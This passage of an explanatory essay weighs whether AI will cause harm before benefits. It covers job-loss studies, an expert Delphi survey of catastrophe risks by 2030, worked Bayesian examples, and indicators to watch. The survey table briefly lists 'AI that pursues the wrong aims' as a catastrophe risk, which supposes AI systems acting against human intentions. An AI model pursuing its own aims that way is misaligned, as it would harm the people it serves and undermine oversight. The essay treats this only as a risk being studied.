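| Software | Attackers can turn published repairs into attacks | 30% more releases, and faster discovery of flaws | Fairly clear for both |
| Breast screening | Possible treatment of harmless cancers | 29% more cancers found with less work | Strong, from a randomised trial |

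The start date affects the result. The job studies begin with ChatGPT in November 2022, but AlphaFold's test took place in 2020 and the Swedish trial began in 2021. Counting all AI since 2020 allows both benefits to be included, while counting only chatbots and their successors excludes them and makes it easier to conclude that harm came first. Either choice is defensible if it applies to harms and benefits alike.

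### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The record so far covers only harms that have already happened, but many people who expect AI to make things worse are thinking of a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries how likely a catastrophe was by late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

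Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 kinds. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or human rights.

They did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies take no new precautions against AI risks. In the other, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophic outcome over the five years.

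| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues the wrong aims | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if no new precautions were taken. We can't add these chances up because the risks overlap, and the experts weren't asked how likely at least one catastrophe was. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they were different descriptions of the same few disasters, the chance might be little more than 21.5%.

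"Catastrophic" also covers events of very different sizes. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, so a cyberattack could qualify without making the year a bad one for most people. A death toll of a million would be far worse. An expert who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking mainly of the financial loss or mainly of the deaths.

The averages may be too high as well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts are not trained forecasters, that worried people may be more willing to take part, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. An average also hides disagreement, which was greatest about the worst outcomes. An average of about 21.5% could come from everybody giving roughly that answer, or from a fifth of the panel saying 80% and the rest saying 7%.

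It is too early to check the estimates against events. If a 21.5% risk is spread evenly over five years, the chance of a catastrophe in the first 15 months is about 6%, so the absence of one in that time would be only weak evidence that the estimate was too high. It will also be hard to decide which scenario to score, because companies have taken some new precautions since 2025, such as letting in outside evaluators, and the study left each expert to imagine what "practical" precautions would include.

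The study's questions covered only harm. An expert who expected a catastrophe in 2029 would have given the same answers whether they believed that a golden age would follow or that humanity would never recover.

### What early harm says about recovery

If clear, widespread harm from AI appeared in the next few years, the "worse" half of the worse-before-better claim would look stronger, and many people would treat the whole claim as confirmed. An example with invented numbers shows how that harm would affect the "better" half.

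A forecaster assigns a starting probability to each of the four orders and estimates how likely early harm would be under each. She puts that chance at 20% even under "better throughout", because she might mistake an ordinary recession for harm from AI. To update, she multiplies each order's starting probability by its chance of early harm, then divides each product by the sum of all four, which is 52%.

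| Order | Starting probability | Chance of seeing early harm | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse then better | 35% | 0.8 | 28% | 54% |
| Better then worse | 20% | 0.3 | 6% | 12% |
| Worse throughout | 15% | 0.8 | 12% | 23% |
| Better throughout | 30% | 0.2 | 6% | 12% |

The appearance of harm raises the probability of "worse then better" from 35% to 54%, but it also raises the probability of "worse throughout" by the same factor, from 15% to 23%. Among the futures that begin with harm, the odds of recovery against no recovery therefore stay at 7 to 3 (35 to 15 before any harm appeared, and 28 to 12 afterwards).

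The odds stay the same because early harm is equally likely under both orders. Especially severe harm might lower the odds of recovery. Suppose severe harm has a 90% chance under "worse throughout" and a 70% chance under "worse then better". Seeing such harm would then lower the chance of recovery from 70% to about 64%. Early harm can never show that benefits will follow, because nobody has a reason to expect more of it in futures that recover than in futures that don't.

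An observation is evidence about recovery only if its probability depends on whether recovery is coming. Suppose the forecaster thinks displaced workers have a 60% chance of finding jobs at similar pay within a year if the economy is going to recover, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If they find such jobs, the odds of recovery triple from 7:3 to 7:1, which raises its probability from 70% to about 88%. If they don't, the odds halve to 7:6, or about 54%. Evidence that a government has already paid for income support, or that attackers have fewer security flaws to use, could shift the odds in the same way.

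The same arithmetic shows that we can learn little from the absence of widespread harm as of 2026. Suppose the chance of seeing none by now was 90% under the two orders that start with harm and 98% under the other two. The probability of "worse then better" then falls from 35% to about 34%. A forecaster who expected trouble in the 2030s has almost no reason to change her mind.

### Mistakes in keeping score

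Harm that arrives at the same time as AI may have another cause, as the dispute over remote work shows. Firms' own explanations can also mislead, since a firm that has lost customers may blame its layoffs on AI, and one that did replace people with AI may prefer not to mention it. The safest comparisons are between similar firms or regions that adopted AI at different times, though even these can mislead if the early adopters were already growing faster.

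Counts of incidents partly measure how willing people are to report them. Gizmodo cites a finding by TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracking company, that crypto scams rose by 456% in a year because of deepfakes. If the true number of scams had only doubled, but the share of scams reported had risen from 10% to 28%, the number of reports would still have risen by 460%. New disclosure laws will probably also raise the number of known AI incidents by increasing reporting. A survey that asks a random sample of people whether they have lost money to fraud avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report.

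Benefits often go unnoticed because each person's share is small. If a firm decides not to hire a graduate at $50,000 a year because of AI, she will notice. If AI saves 50,000 people a dollar each, the total is the same, but the saving is unlikely to be reported. Other benefits come late. If AI helps radiologists find cancers earlier, any fall in deaths will appear years later.

Lost jobs and cyberattacks show up quickly and have identifiable victims, while cheaper services and longer lives show up slowly and are spread over millions of people. Even a technology that did more good than harm every year could therefore seem to make things worse before making them better, because observers found the harm sooner.

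Deadlines and measures also change. Amodei's window closes in spring 2030 if we count from his original forecast, but in January 2031 if we count from his later essay on technological adolescence. In the Stanford payroll study, the shortfall among young workers grew by about a quarter, from 15% to 19%, on the measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use. Early versions of the study gave 13%, but that figure came from a more complex calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with the latest 19% would wrongly suggest a rise of nearly half.

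### What to watch from 2027 to 2030

The worse-before-better claim is wrong if no bad period comes, or if one comes and doesn't end. So for several of the indicators below, opposite results would both count against it. The thresholds are only suggestions.

| What to watch | More likely to be true if | Less likely to be true if |
|---|---|---|
| Young people in exposed occupations | The shortfall passes 25% and spreads to workers over 30, then narrows | It closes without spreading, or spreads and keeps growing |
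| Firms that end remote work | They still hire few juniors | They hire juniors again while using more AI |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 in work | It falls by 3 points or more, then rises | It stays steady, or falls and stays low |
| Time displaced workers take to find similar pay | It lengthens, then shortens | It never lengthens, or keeps lengthening |
| Software releases and the number of people using them | They start to catch up with coding activity after a slow start | They stay flat however much code AI writes |
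| Help for people who lose their jobs | Congress pays for it after unemployment has risen | Congress pays for it in time, or never does |

The first row is the easiest to follow because the Stanford team has promised to update its main results every month. The second would help most to settle why young workers are struggling. If junior hiring recovered wherever people returned to the office, the strongest current evidence of early harm from AI would largely disappear.

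The share of people in work is a better guide than the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job. Limiting it to ages 25 to 54 removes most students and retired people. It should be read alongside household incomes, because government payments could keep those up even if fewer people had work.

The last row could change soon. Democrats won full control of Congress in November, according to the Los Angeles Times, and several of the stalled bills on AI and jobs came from Democratic senators. President Trump can still veto what they pass.

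We will probably learn more from these indicators about harm than about recovery. If a bad period began in 2029, every figure available in 2030 would look the same whether the period was going to end in 2034 or never.
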